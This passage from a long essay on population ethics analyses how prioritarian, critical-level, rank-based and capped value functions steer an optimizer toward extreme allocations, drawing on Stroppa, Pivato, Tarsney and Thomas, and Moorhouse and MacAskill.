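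When lives take fewer resources to sustain, the square root leads to more people with worse lives. If upkeep were 0.01 units per person instead of 1, it would lead to 50,000 people at welfare 0.01. Increasing the budget to a million units, with the original upkeep, raises the number of people to 500,000 but leaves their welfare at 1.

### Copies of the cheapest life

Everyone in these populations has the same welfare, because a concave function ranks equal shares highest when people are equally efficient. An optimizer would also make everyone the same kind of being. Suppose it can create two kinds of minds that are identical except that the first needs 1 unit of upkeep and the second needs 0.99. With the square root as the value function, spending everything on the first kind produces a value of 500, and spending everything on the second produces about 502.5. The optimizer therefore creates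 about 505 minds of the second kind and none of the first.

This is the same corner solution as in the first section, with kinds of life in place of recipients. The square root makes returns diminish within each life, but each additional life of the same kind adds as much value as the first. The kind with even a small advantage therefore receives the whole allocation.

The best kind is the one with the highest value of r^p/c^(1−p), where c is the resources it needs for upkeep and r is the welfare it gets from each unit of resources beyond that. At p = 0.1, halving the upkeep raises this value by 87%, while doubling the rate of welfare raises it by only 7%. At p = 0.9 these percentages are reversed. Under strong priority for the worse off, the best world is therefore filled with the lives that need the least upkeep, even if they are poor at turning further resources into welfare.

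### What a missing person counts for

The table only includes values of γ below 1, while the power family protected people from an arbitrarily efficient rival when γ was 1 or higher. With a fixed population, adding a constant to the transformation function g doesn't change any ranking, because every option contains the same number of people. When the number of people can change, the constant can affect rankings, because a person who never exists adds nothing to the sum.

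At γ = 2, for example, g(w) = −1/w, which is negative for every positive level of welfare. Each additional happy person lowers the sum, so the best outcome is an empty world. If the optimizer has to create someone, it creates one person with welfare 999. At γ = 1, the logarithm is negative for lives below welfare 1 and positive for lives above it, and the optimizer creates 218 people with welfare of about 3.6 each. But which lives have welfare 1 depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Anyone who uses these curves for variable populations has to choose the level at which a life scores zero, a choice that earlier sections could ignore.

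### The Monstrous Conclusion

The Monstrous Conclusion holds that for any population, there is a better one consisting of a single person. Stroppa asks us to imagine a hundred billion people with excellent lives, full of pleasure, understanding and close relationships, and free of pain and domination. A theory that implies the conclusion ranks some population of one, the Monster, above this population. Unlike Nozick's utility monster, the Monster takes nothing from other people, because they never exist. It also isn't better off than anyone else, so neither harm nor inequality can explain our unease.

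Most well-known population axiologies imply the conclusion:

- **Total views** add up welfare, so a Monster with more welfare than the whole population ranks higher.
- **Average views** rank the Monster higher as soon as its welfare exceeds the population's average.
- **Critical-level views** subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding. The Monster can make up for the subtraction with more welfare.
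- **Combined views** behave like the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. The Monster can have both a higher total and a higher average.

Stroppa adds that person-affecting views also favor the Monster. These views give more weight to making people better off than to adding happy people, and the Monster could be a member of the original population whose welfare rises enormously.

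Comparing populations by their worst-off member has the same implication, and the Monster doesn't need to be very happy. One person at welfare 6 ranks above a population with a billion people at 1,000 and one at 5. With the 1,000 units, an optimizer following this rule creates one person at 999, as it would under the plain sum. Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, link giving all the weight to a single worst-off person to what they call a reversed repugnant conclusion, a preference for a very small population with high welfare.

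Ordinary prioritarian sums also imply the Monstrous Conclusion if g has no upper bound. With the square root, 500 people at welfare 1 score 500, so a Monster with welfare above 250,000 ranks higher. The optimizer in the example can't create such a Monster because its 1,000 units of resources produce at most 999 units of welfare. But if one possible being could turn each unit beyond its upkeep into r units of welfare, an optimizer using the square root would give it r units on top of its upkeep. At r = 100, the being has welfare 10,000, and the remaining resources support about 450 ordinary people. Once r reaches 999, the optimizer gives the being everything and creates nobody else.

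### Asymptotic prioritarianism

Stroppa's remedy is asymptotic prioritarianism. Its transformation function always gives a life more value when its welfare is higher, but that value never reaches an upper limit. The combined value of many lives can exceed the limit, so some populations rank above every possible Monster.

The function g(w) = w/(k + w) is 0 at zero welfare, ½ at welfare k and always below 1. At k = 1, the optimizer again creates 500 people at welfare 1, but the efficient being never gets more than 1 unit beyond its upkeep. This surplus is 0.19 units at r = 100 and only 0.002 at r = 1,000,000.

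An upper limit on the value of a life doesn't by itself prevent the Monstrous Conclusion. The function −1/w never rises above zero, but it still implies that conclusion, because every life has negative value and a population of one very happy person lowers the total least. The limit can prevent the conclusion only if some lives have positive value.

It also matters how quickly the curve approaches its limit. With w/(k + w), the best use of the 1,000 units gives each person a welfare of about √k:

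| k | Best use of 1,000 units | People at welfare 1 needed to outrank every Monster | Level from which no gain outweighs raising someone from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 people at 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 91 people at 10 | 101 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 people at 99 | 10,001 | 100 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 person at 999 | 1,000,001 | 1 trillion |

In the last row, the function avoids the Monstrous Conclusion, but the optimizer still creates only one person. The curve is nearly straight up to welfare 999, so the limit has little effect at this budget. With a budget of a million units, the optimizer would create about 999 people at welfare 1,000. In the first row, two people at welfare 1 rank above one person at any welfare level, which seems far too strong. A designer has to choose a value of k that balances these two problems.

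### The Trade-off Condition and absolute priority

The last column of the table shows the main cost of asymptotic prioritarianism. Stroppa argues that prioritarians have already accepted something close to it. Imagine someone who would move 101 units of welfare from a person at 1,000 to a person at 10, but would refuse if a single unit got lost on the way. This person would be a prioritarian in name only. He therefore requires that, for some multiplier m above 1, any gain Δ to a person at any level wᵢ counts for more than a gain of mΔ to someone at some higher level wⱼ:

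g(wᵢ + Δ) − g(wᵢ) > g(wⱼ + mΔ) − g(wⱼ).

In his example, m is 1.01 and the better-off person has 100 times as much welfare. Giving 100 units to someone at 10 is better than giving 101 to someone at 1,000, which is better than giving 102.01 to someone at 100,000, and so on. The gain is more than twice its original size after 70 steps and more than a million times after 1,389. By transitivity, the first gain is better than any of the later ones.

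This leads to Stroppa's Trade-off Condition: for any gain and any multiplier, however large, there is a level of welfare so high that the multiplied gain counts for less there than the original gain does lower down. He finds this troubling but accepts it in order to give the worse off more than trivial priority. The required level of welfare rises quickly with the multiplier, which makes the condition less alarming. If each step multiplies welfare by 100, then when the multiplier reaches 2, the better-off person has 10^140 times as much welfare as the worse-off person.

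Asymptotic prioritarianism also implies the Absolute Priority Condition, which is stronger than the Trade-off Condition. It says that for any gain to someone at any level, there is a higher level at which no gain, however large, would count for as much. Under the Trade-off Condition, the higher level can depend on the multiplier, whereas the Absolute Priority Condition requires a single level that works for every multiplier.

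The square root meets only the weaker condition. Raising someone from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum. A gain of a million to someone at 250 billion adds slightly less than 1, but a gain of two million adds about 2. With w/(100 + w), no gain to anyone at 10,000 or above can outweigh raising someone from 0 to 1.

Stroppa defends the stronger condition by asking whether we need to know how much Scrooge McDuck would benefit from the same resources before we give a meal to a hungry child. The example is persuasive because the child is hungry, but the condition also covers tiny gains to people who are doing well. With the function w/(100 + w), raising someone from 1,000 to 1,000.01 counts for more than any gain to a person at 122 million.

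He also argues that every way of avoiding the Monstrous Conclusion leads to something similar. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If the conclusion is false, some population P isn't worse than any Monster, however happy.
2. The same people could have had miserable lives, and some Monster would then have been better.
3. We can get from the miserable version to P in a finite number of steps, each giving one person a small gain.
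4. At some step, the population must stop being worse than some Monster and become one that no Monster can outrank.
5. At that step, one small gain to one person matters at least as much as any gain to the Monster.

The argument doesn't assume that value is a sum, so switching to a theory that isn't additive won't avoid it. It leaves open how small the step is and where it falls. Stroppa's condition is stronger because it applies at every level of welfare. He thinks that restricting it to some levels would create a threshold nobody could justify. For example, a curve that rises normally and then suddenly goes flat avoids the Monstrous Conclusion without satisfying the Absolute Priority Condition, but any welfare beyond that exact point doesn't matter.

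Lee (2025) reaches a more pessimistic result in *The Utility Monster*. He argues that rejecting a close variant of the Monstrous Conclusion, about worlds of excellent human lives, is inconsistent with several other plausible premises. In his view, every axiology must be monstrous in one way or another.

### A worse Repugnant Conclusion

Limiting how much each life can count does not limit the number of lives. Under any prioritarian sum that gives barely good lives positive value, a large enough population of them outranks any population of excellent lives, sometimes even with less total welfare. The table shows how many people at welfare 0.01 are needed to outrank the first section's ten billion people at welfare 100.

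| Function | Lives at 0.01 needed | Their total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | More than 100 trillion | More than 1 trillion |
| w/(100 + w) | More than about 50 trillion | About 500 billion |
| Square root | More than 1 trillion | About 10 billion |

A total utilitarian ranks the crowd higher only if it contains more total welfare, but a prioritarian using the square root has to rank it higher even when it contains only about 1% as much welfare as the smaller population. Parfit proposed restricting prioritarianism to fixed populations for this reason, but that would leave an optimizer without guidance on how many people to create. Stroppa agrees that a simple sum of asymptotic values isn't a promising population axiology and recommends combining the asymptotic value function with another theory.

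### Critical levels

A critical level is the welfare a new person must have for their existence to make the outcome better. In a prioritarian sum, we subtract g(c) from each person's score, where c is the critical level. With the square root and the 1,000 units, a critical level of 1 reduces the best population from 500 people at welfare 1 to 146 people at welfare of about 5.8. A critical level of 9 reduces it to 26 people at welfare of about 37.

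If g also has an upper limit, the theory avoids both conclusions. Barely good lives fall below the critical level, so adding them makes things worse, and no Monster can count for more than the limit. Stroppa finds this combination one of the two most promising among the theories he considers.

The drawback is that some good lives count against a population. Suppose we use plain welfare with a critical level of 9. Ten billion people at welfare 8 then rank below an empty world, even though they are all glad to be alive. Adding one person at −1 subtracts 10, while adding eleven people at 8 subtracts 11. The function therefore ranks creating one person whose life isn't worth living above creating eleven whose lives are. Arrhenius named this the Sadistic Conclusion. Lowering the critical level shrinks the range of good lives that count as bad, but it also lets large populations with worse lives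 outrank smaller, better-off ones again.

A critical range avoids treating these lives as bad, though adding a life within the range doesn't count in favor of a population either. But Rozas (2024) argues that total views with a critical range still lead to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the better population combines many terrible lives with a vast number of barely good ones. Similarly, with a single critical level of 9, a population of ten billion people at 100 ranks below one with ten billion people at −100 and more than 200 trillion at 9.01. Whether this is repugnant depends on how good a life at 9.01 is, although the lives at −100 are terrible in any case.

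Critical levels also apply only to new people. With the level at 9, creating a million people at welfare 100 adds 91 million to the sum. Giving ten billion existing people 0.01 units each adds 100 million, so it ranks higher. *Repugnant conclusions* (Spears and Budolfson, 2021) shows that many rankings said to escape the Repugnant Conclusion still lead to some instances of it, because the formal definitions leave out some cases that are just as repugnant.

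### Sider's diminishing value of added lives

Instead of subtracting from each life, a function could give each further life less weight. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, describes a theory he calls geometrism. It orders people with welfare of zero or more from best off to worst off and divides each person's welfare by a growing power of a number r slightly above 1:

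u₁ + u₂/r + u₃/r² + …

It adds up negative welfare separately, starting with the worst off. If everyone has the same positive welfare u, the sum never exceeds u/(1 − 1/r). With r = 1.01, this is 101u, so any number of people at 0.01 count for less than one person at 2, and the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow.

Sider wanted to refute the philosopher James Hudson's claim that every compromise between total and average views fails for the same reason. Suppose someone creates a hermit who has a good life and never affects anyone else. On the average view, creating the hermit is wrong if the ancient Egyptians were very happy, because it lowers the average, and right if they were miserable. Under geometrism, it is right in both cases, because adding a person with positive welfare always raises the sum.

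But geometrism favors inequality. With r = 1.01, two people at 100 each score 199.0, while one at 150 and one at 50 score 199.5. In a population of 1,000, a unit of welfare counts about 20,750 times more for the best-off person than for the worst-off. An optimizer with the 1,000 units would create one person at 999. The theory also discounts misery. Any number of people at −100 subtract less than 10,100 from the total, so one person at 10,100 would outweigh them all. Sider mentions the extreme distributive results and doesn't endorse the theory.

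Stroppa suggests that adding an asymptotic curve would correct this, since it gives extra weight to the worse off. The curve helps, but the discount for rank is strong. If an optimizer uses w/(100 + w) with r = 1.01 to divide welfare among 1,000 equally efficient people, it gives the last person nothing until the average reaches about 2,800 units, when the first person has about 14,300. An r closer to 1 would make the division more equal, but the problem would return in much larger populations.

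### Pivato's rank-additive theories

In *Rank-additive population axiology*, Pivato (2018) studies a larger family that includes Sider's theory. A rank-additive function orders people by welfare, transforms each person's welfare using a curve that can differ by position, and adds the results. In one of his examples, the person at position n with welfare w contributes n(1 − e^(−w/n)). As w rises, this contribution approaches a limit of 1 for the best-off person, 2 for the second best-off, and so on.

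This function meets Pivato's condition against utility monsters, which requires that for any number N, some population rank above every population of N people. Stroppa considers the condition too strong, because it would not be monstrous for some group of billions of flourishing people to rank above any other population, as it would be for a single Monster. The function still implies the Repugnant Conclusion, because a barely good life far down the ranking contributes almost its full welfare.

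If a value function ranks people from the best off down, it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if the contributions of barely good lives shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite amount. But an inequality-averse function has to give at least as much weight to a unit of welfare lower in the ranking as to one higher up. Pivato proves that no function can meet both requirements. A function that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion can still be inequality-averse among people above some low level of welfare, but below that level it has to favor inequality, more and more strongly further down the ranking.

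The results below that level can be severe. Pivato describes a world where some people have welfare 100 and a billion times as many have 0.1. If the first group is large enough, the function ranks raising one person in that group from 100 to 100.0002 above raising everyone in the second group from 0.1 to 1.

A function can also rank people from the worst off up and give less weight to those who are better off. Asheim and Zuber's rank-discounted utilitarianism does this. It penalizes inequality at every level and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. With weights of 0.99, 0.99², 0.99³ and so on applied to the square root of welfare, the best use of the 1,000 units is 106 people with a welfare of about 8.4 each. With a million units it is 125 people at about 8,000, and with a billion it is still 125 people, at about 8 million. The number of people depends almost entirely on the discount, so further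 resources make the same small population richer, which is the reverse of what happens under a prioritarian sum.

Pivato shows that this theory can also undervalue the future. In his example, an asteroid threatens a world where 10 billion people have welfare 100 and 50 people have welfare 99. The inhabitants can send some people to a lunar colony that will certainly grow into a civilization of a trillion people at welfare 1,000,000, or use the same resources to raise the 50 people to 100, perhaps by minor cosmetic surgery. If there are enough people at 100, the theory ranks the surgery higher, because everyone in the new civilization would rank behind billions of less well-off people and their lives would have almost no weight. The theory also ranks a vast utopia lower as it grows if a tiny fixed fraction of its people have lives not worth living, and eventually ranks it below a lifeless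 galaxy.

### Dependence on distant lives

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) calls a theory additive if each person contributes to the total independently. The prioritarian sums and fixed critical levels above are additive, but theories that use rank are not. Under rank-based theories, as with Buchak's rank weights, the right choice can depend on people it doesn't affect, including people who died long ago or live on distant planets.

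Sider admits that this problem affects his own theory if there are two hermits. Suppose Ada has welfare 100, Ben has 10, and we can give either 1 unit to Ada or 2 units to Ben. With r = 1.01 and nobody between them in the ranking, we should help Ben. But if at least 69 ancient Egyptians had welfare between 10 and 100, we should help Ada. An optimizer following this theory might therefore need to know the welfare of people who died long ago before deciding whom to help.

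Pivato considers ignoring some of these people, but each way of doing so causes other problems. If we count only people in the present and future, for instance, the ranking of two policies could change when David Bowie dies, because his death would move everyone below him up a position. If we count only people whose welfare we know, discovering an ancient city could reverse a current decision. He prefers to count everyone, assign probabilities to what we don't know and maximize expected value. The resulting advice is consistent but still depends on guesses about the welfare of the dead.

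Stroppa considers this dependence reason enough to reject any theory in which rank matters. Pivato accepts it but suggests reducing it by making the curves for different positions as similar as possible, except near zero, where they must differ to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Opposition to inequality would then come from the shape of the curves rather than from rank. The more similar the curves are, the closer the theory comes to an ordinary prioritarian sum for everyone with a reasonably good life. Unless the curves have an upper limit, it would then imply the Monstrous Conclusion again.

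## Decide whether to cap the value of the whole world

Stroppa limits what each life can contribute. A simpler proposal caps the value of the whole world, however many people exist and however happy they are. This fits a common intuition that a peaceful world of a hundred billion flourishing people would already be nearly as good as a world can get. But whether a cap keeps an optimizer away from extremes depends on the quantity it is applied to, and the most obvious version leaves the optimum unchanged.

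### A smooth cap leaves the ranking alone

The first section showed that taking the square root of total welfare doesn't change the ranking of options whose outcomes are certain. The same is true of any strictly increasing function f, with or without an upper bound. If W(x) is the total value of outcome x before capping, then f(W(x)) > f(W(y)) exactly when W(x) > W(y), so any outcome that was best before capping is still best.

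With the 1,000 units from the previous section, for example, maximizing the plain sum of welfare leads to one person at welfare 999, since five hundred people at welfare 1 have a total of 500. If we cap the total W with 1 − e^(−W/10), both worlds score almost exactly 1, but the world with one person is ahead by about 2 × 10^(−22), so a maximizer still chooses it.

A flat ceiling, where value equals W up to some level and then stays there, does change the ranking. When Ada, Ben and Cal shared 100 units at rates of 1, 2 and 3, an equal split produced 200 units of welfare, and giving everything to Cal produced 300. With a ceiling of 200, these two divisions tie, along with every other division in which Cal gets at least as much as Ada. Giving everything to Cal is still optimal, but it is no longer the only optimum. The optimizer's choice among the tied divisions depends on something outside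 the value function, such as the order in which it searches.

A flat ceiling also means that some losses of welfare don't reduce the value of the world. If a world contains 600 units of welfare and the ceiling is 200, destroying two thirds of everyone's welfare leaves the world's value unchanged.

The other way to change the optimum is to cap each component separately and then add them. Suppose an agent can divide 100 units of resources between pleasure, which grows by 9 per unit, and knowledge, which grows by 1. Under any increasing function of their sum, all the units go to pleasure. If a component of size x instead contributes 1 − e^(−x/k), the arithmetic is the same as for Max and Amy in the second section, so knowledge gets most of the units at k = 10 and none at k = 1,000. Separate caps therefore guarantee a mixture only if the agent has enough resources to get near them.

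### One best use for every galaxy

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organization Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how much value is lost when the future falls short of the best one humanity could realistically achieve. They give the best achievable future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0, and use gambles between the two to define the values in between. For instance, a future has value 0.5 if it is as good as a gamble with equal chances of the best future and extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5. A moral view is easygoing if many of the futures we might stumble into are mostly great on that view, and fussy if very few are.

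This scale measures the size of differences in value, which a ranking leaves out. A smooth cap can't change which world is best, but it can shrink the gap in value between that world and an ordinary wonderful one. On an easygoing view, little value would be lost if an optimizer missed the extreme or left some resources to others.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, free and wonderfully happy, with little suffering among animals or digital minds. On views without a cap, such as total utilitarianism, the greatest achievable value grows roughly in proportion to resources, so this utopia achieves close to none of it because it occupies a single solar system. Even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the available value, since humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion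 galaxies.

When each region contributes to the total independently, the best future fills those galaxies with copies of whichever arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources. They suggest this arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. This is the same corner solution as the world full of copies of the mind that needs the fewest resources, on a much larger scale.

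An optimizer would lose more by choosing another arrangement if the best one is far ahead. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect it to be, because in the distributions of wealth, city sizes and scientific citations, a few cases are much larger than the rest. Their direct evidence about experiences is thin. In one survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This doesn't establish how much engineered experiences would vary, but any lead is enough to produce the corner solution.

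A future with a tiny score isn't necessarily bleak. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of the essay's authors warns of a "missing mood" in this way of measuring. Even without its harms, our own world might achieve only a minute fraction of the value that is possible.

### A cap on the universe

One might cap the value of the whole universe to make common-sense utopia score higher. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this would change almost nothing in practice. The universe is so large, and may contain so many other civilizations, that humanity can change the total only slightly, and a smooth value function is nearly linear over such a small change.

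Let one unit be the most value that humanity could ever add, and suppose the capped value of a universe containing W units is W/(0.01 + W). If nobody else exists, using half of humanity's resources adds 99% as much capped value as using all of them. Now suppose other civilizations already contribute 153 units. This would be about right if life were equally common everywhere, since Tarsney and Thomas put the whole universe at at least 154 times the size of the part we can reach. Using half of humanity's resources then adds only 50.2% as much capped value as using all of them.

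However, the argument needs a further assumption about the curve. With 1 − e^(−W/0.01), half the resources achieve nearly all the value humanity could add, whether or not anyone else exists. Adding a background total W₀ multiplies every difference in value between humanity's options by the same factor, e^(−W₀/0.01), so the comparisons among them stay the same. The curve is nearly straight over humanity's range only if we replace 0.01 with a number much larger than 1.

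Anyone who sets a cap with the whole universe in mind would probably choose such a number, because otherwise the universe's value would have been at the cap before humans existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion is therefore reasonable for the most natural caps, but the size of the universe doesn't prove it for every bounded function.

### Averages in a crowded universe

Other theories limit how much population size matters without capping value. On the average view, population size doesn't matter, and on the combined views from the previous section, it hardly matters once a population is large. Tarsney and Thomas prove that when a choice leaves enough people unaffected, both kinds of theory lead to nearly the same choices as a sum with a critical level.

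The calculation for the average view is short. Suppose the unaffected background contains N people with average welfare c, and we add n people whose welfare totals T. The average changes by

(T − cn)/(N + n).

If N is far larger than n, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the average view ranks the options by T − cn, which is total welfare minus a critical level of c for each new person.

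Suppose ten billion people have welfare 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or add a trillion people at 1.5. If nobody else has ever lived, the average view favors raising the existing people, no matter how many people we could add at 1.5. But Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. If these animals count and their welfare averages zero, adding the trillion people raises the average about 150 times as much as raising the existing people to 2.

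The same thing happens to a theory that ranks populations by Atkinson's equally good common level. With a large background population, it turns into a prioritarian sum whose critical level is the background population's common level. The rank-discounted theory from the previous section, with weights of 0.99, 0.99² and so on from the worst off up, becomes much more extreme as the background grows and converges on a form of leximin. If two people are at 98 and 99 and at least about 1,140 others are at 100, raising the first person to 99 counts for more than raising the second to 1,000.

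These theories can therefore lead to the extremes they were supposed to avoid. If the background average is zero, then for any population of excellent lives, the average view ranks adding enough barely good lives above adding that population. With a positive background average, it can rank adding some miserable people above adding many more people whose lives are barely worth living. A simple sum with a critical level has only one of these problems, depending on the level, whereas the average view has both.

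Other agents could also exploit this dependence. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in Andromeda who can communicate but not travel between the galaxies. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of short-lived animals with welfare near zero and send proof to the Milky Way. The average utilitarians would then have to act almost like total utilitarians.

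### A cap on the difference humanity makes

If a large background undoes the limit, an agent could leave the background out. It could apply its theory only to the part of the universe it can still affect, or cap the value of the difference humanity makes instead of the universe's total value. Common-sense utopia can then score well, provided the cap is low enough for one solar system to get near it.

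Leaving out the background can bring agents with identical values into conflict. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, two agents both maximize average welfare among people living from their own time onward. The earlier agent must create either one person at welfare 0, who will die before the later agent chooses, or one person at −1, who will live alongside the later agent's people. The later agent must create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If the earlier agent creates the person at 0, the later agent no longer counts that person and creates the one at 6. If the earlier agent creates the person at −1, the later agent creates the three at 5, because the four people then average 3.5, whereas two would average 2.5. The earlier agent therefore creates the person at −1, since the average is then 3.5 rather than 3. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 and the three at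 5 to this outcome, but they can't reach it if each follows the theory.

Capping the difference has a related drawback that appears only under uncertainty. Suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal probability. A steady plan adds 10 units in either case, leaving a total of 10 or 20. An uneven plan adds 21 units if the background is 0 and 1 unit if it is 10, leaving a total of 21 or 11. The uneven plan gives the universe better prospects, since an equal chance of 11 or 21 beats an equal chance of 10 or 20. But if an addition of d units counts for d/(10 + d), the steady plan scores 0.5 on average and the uneven one about 0.38. Ranking the steady plan higher violates stochastic dominance, and Moorhouse and MacAskill regard this kind of violation as a major problem for such views.

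### Goods and bads under one cap or two

A function that values the difference humanity makes also needs a rule for futures that contain both good and bad things. Let g be the quantity of goods and b the quantity of bads, in units that cancel one for one, and let v be the capped function, with v(0) = 0. A joint cap gives the future a value of v(g − b), while separate caps give it v(g) + v(−b).

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is more natural to cap goods and bads separately, but views that do so are extremely sensitive to bads. Let one unit of goods be a common-sense utopia around one star, and let v(x) = x/(1 + |x|). The utopia on its own scores 0.5. Now suppose civilization fills all 10^22 stars that humanity could affect, and one star's worth of what it produces is bad. The goods score almost 1, the bads score −0.5, and the total is just under 0.5. That one part in 10^22 keeps this future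 from being mostly great and places it slightly below the lone utopia. One part in 10^22 of the world's wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

The cap on bads has a worse consequence when a world is already terrible. With 1,000 units of bads and no goods, this function gives a score of about −0.999. No amount of further suffering can lower the score by as much as 0.001. Adding one thousandth of a unit of goods would therefore make up for any finite amount of additional suffering. For this reason, Moorhouse and MacAskill reject any meaningful lower limit.

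With a joint cap, the universe with one bad star scores almost exactly 1. A joint cap is the only version they find easygoing, but it has a problem they call scale-tipping. A future with a million galaxies of bads and enough galaxies of goods to cancel them exactly has the same value as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes that future mostly great, although it shifts the balance of good and bad by less than one part in 10^17.

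When outcomes are certain, a joint cap ranks them exactly as an uncapped sum would, because its only input is the total, g − b. An optimizer would still fill every galaxy with the most efficient arrangement if it could, although with the cap it would lose little value by stopping at one star.

### A civilization that grows too large

Suppose we cap the goods but leave the bads uncapped, since each additional unit of suffering seems as bad as the last. Consider a civilization that produces one unit of bads for every thousand units of goods, whatever its size. At scale s, it contains s units of goods and s/1,000 units of bads, and its value is

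V(s) = 1 − e^(−s) − s/1,000.

| Scale | Value of goods | Value of bads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | −0.001 | 0.631 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | −0.007 | 0.992 |
| 100 | 1.000 | −0.1 | 0.900 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | −1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | −10 | −9 |

The value is highest where another unit of scale adds as much good as bad, which happens when e^(−s) = 1/1,000, or s = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. Beyond a scale of 1,000 the total is negative, even though goods outnumber bads a thousand to one at every scale.

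An optimizer that could choose the scale would therefore stop at 6.9 and leave the rest of the universe empty. Making the civilization's share of suffering a thousand times smaller would raise the best scale only to 13.8. If the optimizer took over a civilization at scale 10,000 and couldn't improve the mix, its first choice would be to shrink the civilization by more than 99.9%, and it would prefer extinction to leaving the civilization unchanged. This cap avoids filling the universe with one kind of life, but it favors removing almost all of an overwhelmingly happy civilization.

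Raising the cap on goods moves the problem to a larger scale. If we multiply the cap by some number and stretch the curve to match, the best scale and the break-even scale grow by the same factor. Once the best scale exceeds the available resources, the optimizer can't reach the point where growth makes things worse. But the function is then close to linear over the scales it can reach, so the cap loses most of its moderating effect.

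In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit considered and rejected a similar view, on which the value of good lives has an upper limit within each period of history but the disvalue of bad lives does not. Beard and Kaczmarek's *On Theory X and What Matters Most* describes what Parfit called the Absurd Conclusion. Suppose an enormous number of people will live, nearly all of them far better off than most people today, while one in ten billion has a life not worth living. On this view, the outcome is very bad if they all live in a single century, but very good if the same number of people, with the same quality of life, are spread over ten billion centuries.

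The function V produces the same reversal if we apply it to each century and add the results. A civilization of scale 10,000 in one century has value −9. Spread over a thousand centuries, with a scale of 10 in each, it has value of about 990.

We could remove the special role of time by applying one limit to all good lives, wherever and whenever they occur. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that the result is hardly less absurd. Life on Earth might then be good, despite some suffering, but it might be bad if many other planets contained life too, even if nobody there was worse off than people here. The table shows this effect at larger and larger scales.

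Capping both sides doesn't fully solve the problem. Here are four rules applied to the same civilization at two scales:

| Rule | Value at scale 7 | Value at scale 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No cap: g − b | 7.0 | 9,990 |
| Joint cap: 1 − e^(−(g − b)) | 0.999 | Almost exactly 1 |
| Cap on goods only: 1 − e^(−g) − b | 0.992 | −9 |
| Separate caps on both: (1 − e^(−g)) − (1 − e^(−b)) | 0.992 | 0.00005 |

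When goods and bads are capped separately, the value never becomes negative, so the function never ranks extinction above this civilization. But the value still peaks near scale 7 and then falls toward zero, because the goods reach their cap long before the bads do. Only the functions of a single total always rank the larger civilization higher.

Parfit responded by dropping the limit on goods. According to his Simple View, anyone's existence is in itself good if their life is worth living, and the combined goodness of such lives has no upper limit. This avoids both kinds of absurdity but, as Beard and Kaczmarek note, makes the Repugnant Conclusion harder to avoid. Parfit hoped to block it by giving special weight to the best things in life, such as great art and deep relationships, which a world of barely good lives would lack.

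### Caps on separate ideals

In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), the philosopher Larry Temkin sketches another way to limit how much one kind of good can outweigh others. In his capped model, several ideals, such as utility and equality, each add to the goodness of an outcome only up to a maximum. He compares it to gymnastics scoring, where a perfect mark on one part of a routine can't make up for failing the others. Caps can also apply within an ideal, so that unlimited enjoyment of cheeseburgers doesn't automatically outweigh the loss of love.

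This is a flat version of the separate caps on pleasure and knowledge, and it can change which outcome is best. Suppose utility can contribute up to 60 points and equality up to 40. A world with perfect utility and no equality scores 60, so no utility monster can make up for the absence of equality. How well this works depends on which ideals are on the list. If none of them concerns distribution, the optimizer can still reach the utility cap with the fewest resources, by giving them to the most efficient recipient, before it puts any into the other ideals.

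Once one ideal reaches its cap, a tiny gain in another can justify an enormous loss in the first. Suppose utility reaches its cap of 60 points at one trillion units of welfare. A world with one trillion units and 40 points for equality then ranks above a world with three trillion units and 39.9 points for equality. An optimizer would therefore give up two thirds of the second world's welfare to gain a tenth of a point for equality.

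Replacing the flat cap with a smooth curve gives the extra welfare some value, but very little. If utility contributes 60(1 − e^(−u)), where u is welfare in trillions, then raising welfare from 10 trillion to 20 trillion adds less than 0.003 points. We also have to decide whether to subtract suffering before or after capping utility, which raises again the choice between joint and separate caps. Temkin acknowledged that his model has problems with some cases and that a better one might replace it.

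A missing ideal lowers a future's value more if we multiply the components instead of adding them. Moorhouse and MacAskill use multiplication as a simple model of why near-best futures may be rare. If a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six dimensions, the average is 0.78 but the product is only 0.02. A single serious flaw, such as mistreating digital minds, could destroy most of the value of an otherwise excellent future.

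Multiplication has the advantage that an optimizer won't reduce any component to zero, because that would make the whole product zero. If each score rises in proportion to the resources spent on it, the best plan spends equally on all the components until one reaches its maximum, however much their efficiency differs. The logarithm gave the same result for people in the third section.

The critical essay *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the product of these factors can never represent a future worse than extinction, because each factor lies between 0 and 1. Humanity could create such a future by spreading suffering wildlife across the universe or punishing people excessively. The objection is correct, and allowing negative factors wouldn't fix the model, because two factors of −0.5 multiply to +0.25. But the objection applies only to the multiplicative model,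 since Moorhouse and MacAskill explicitly include bads when they compare capped and uncapped views.

### If nobody knows whether value has a cap

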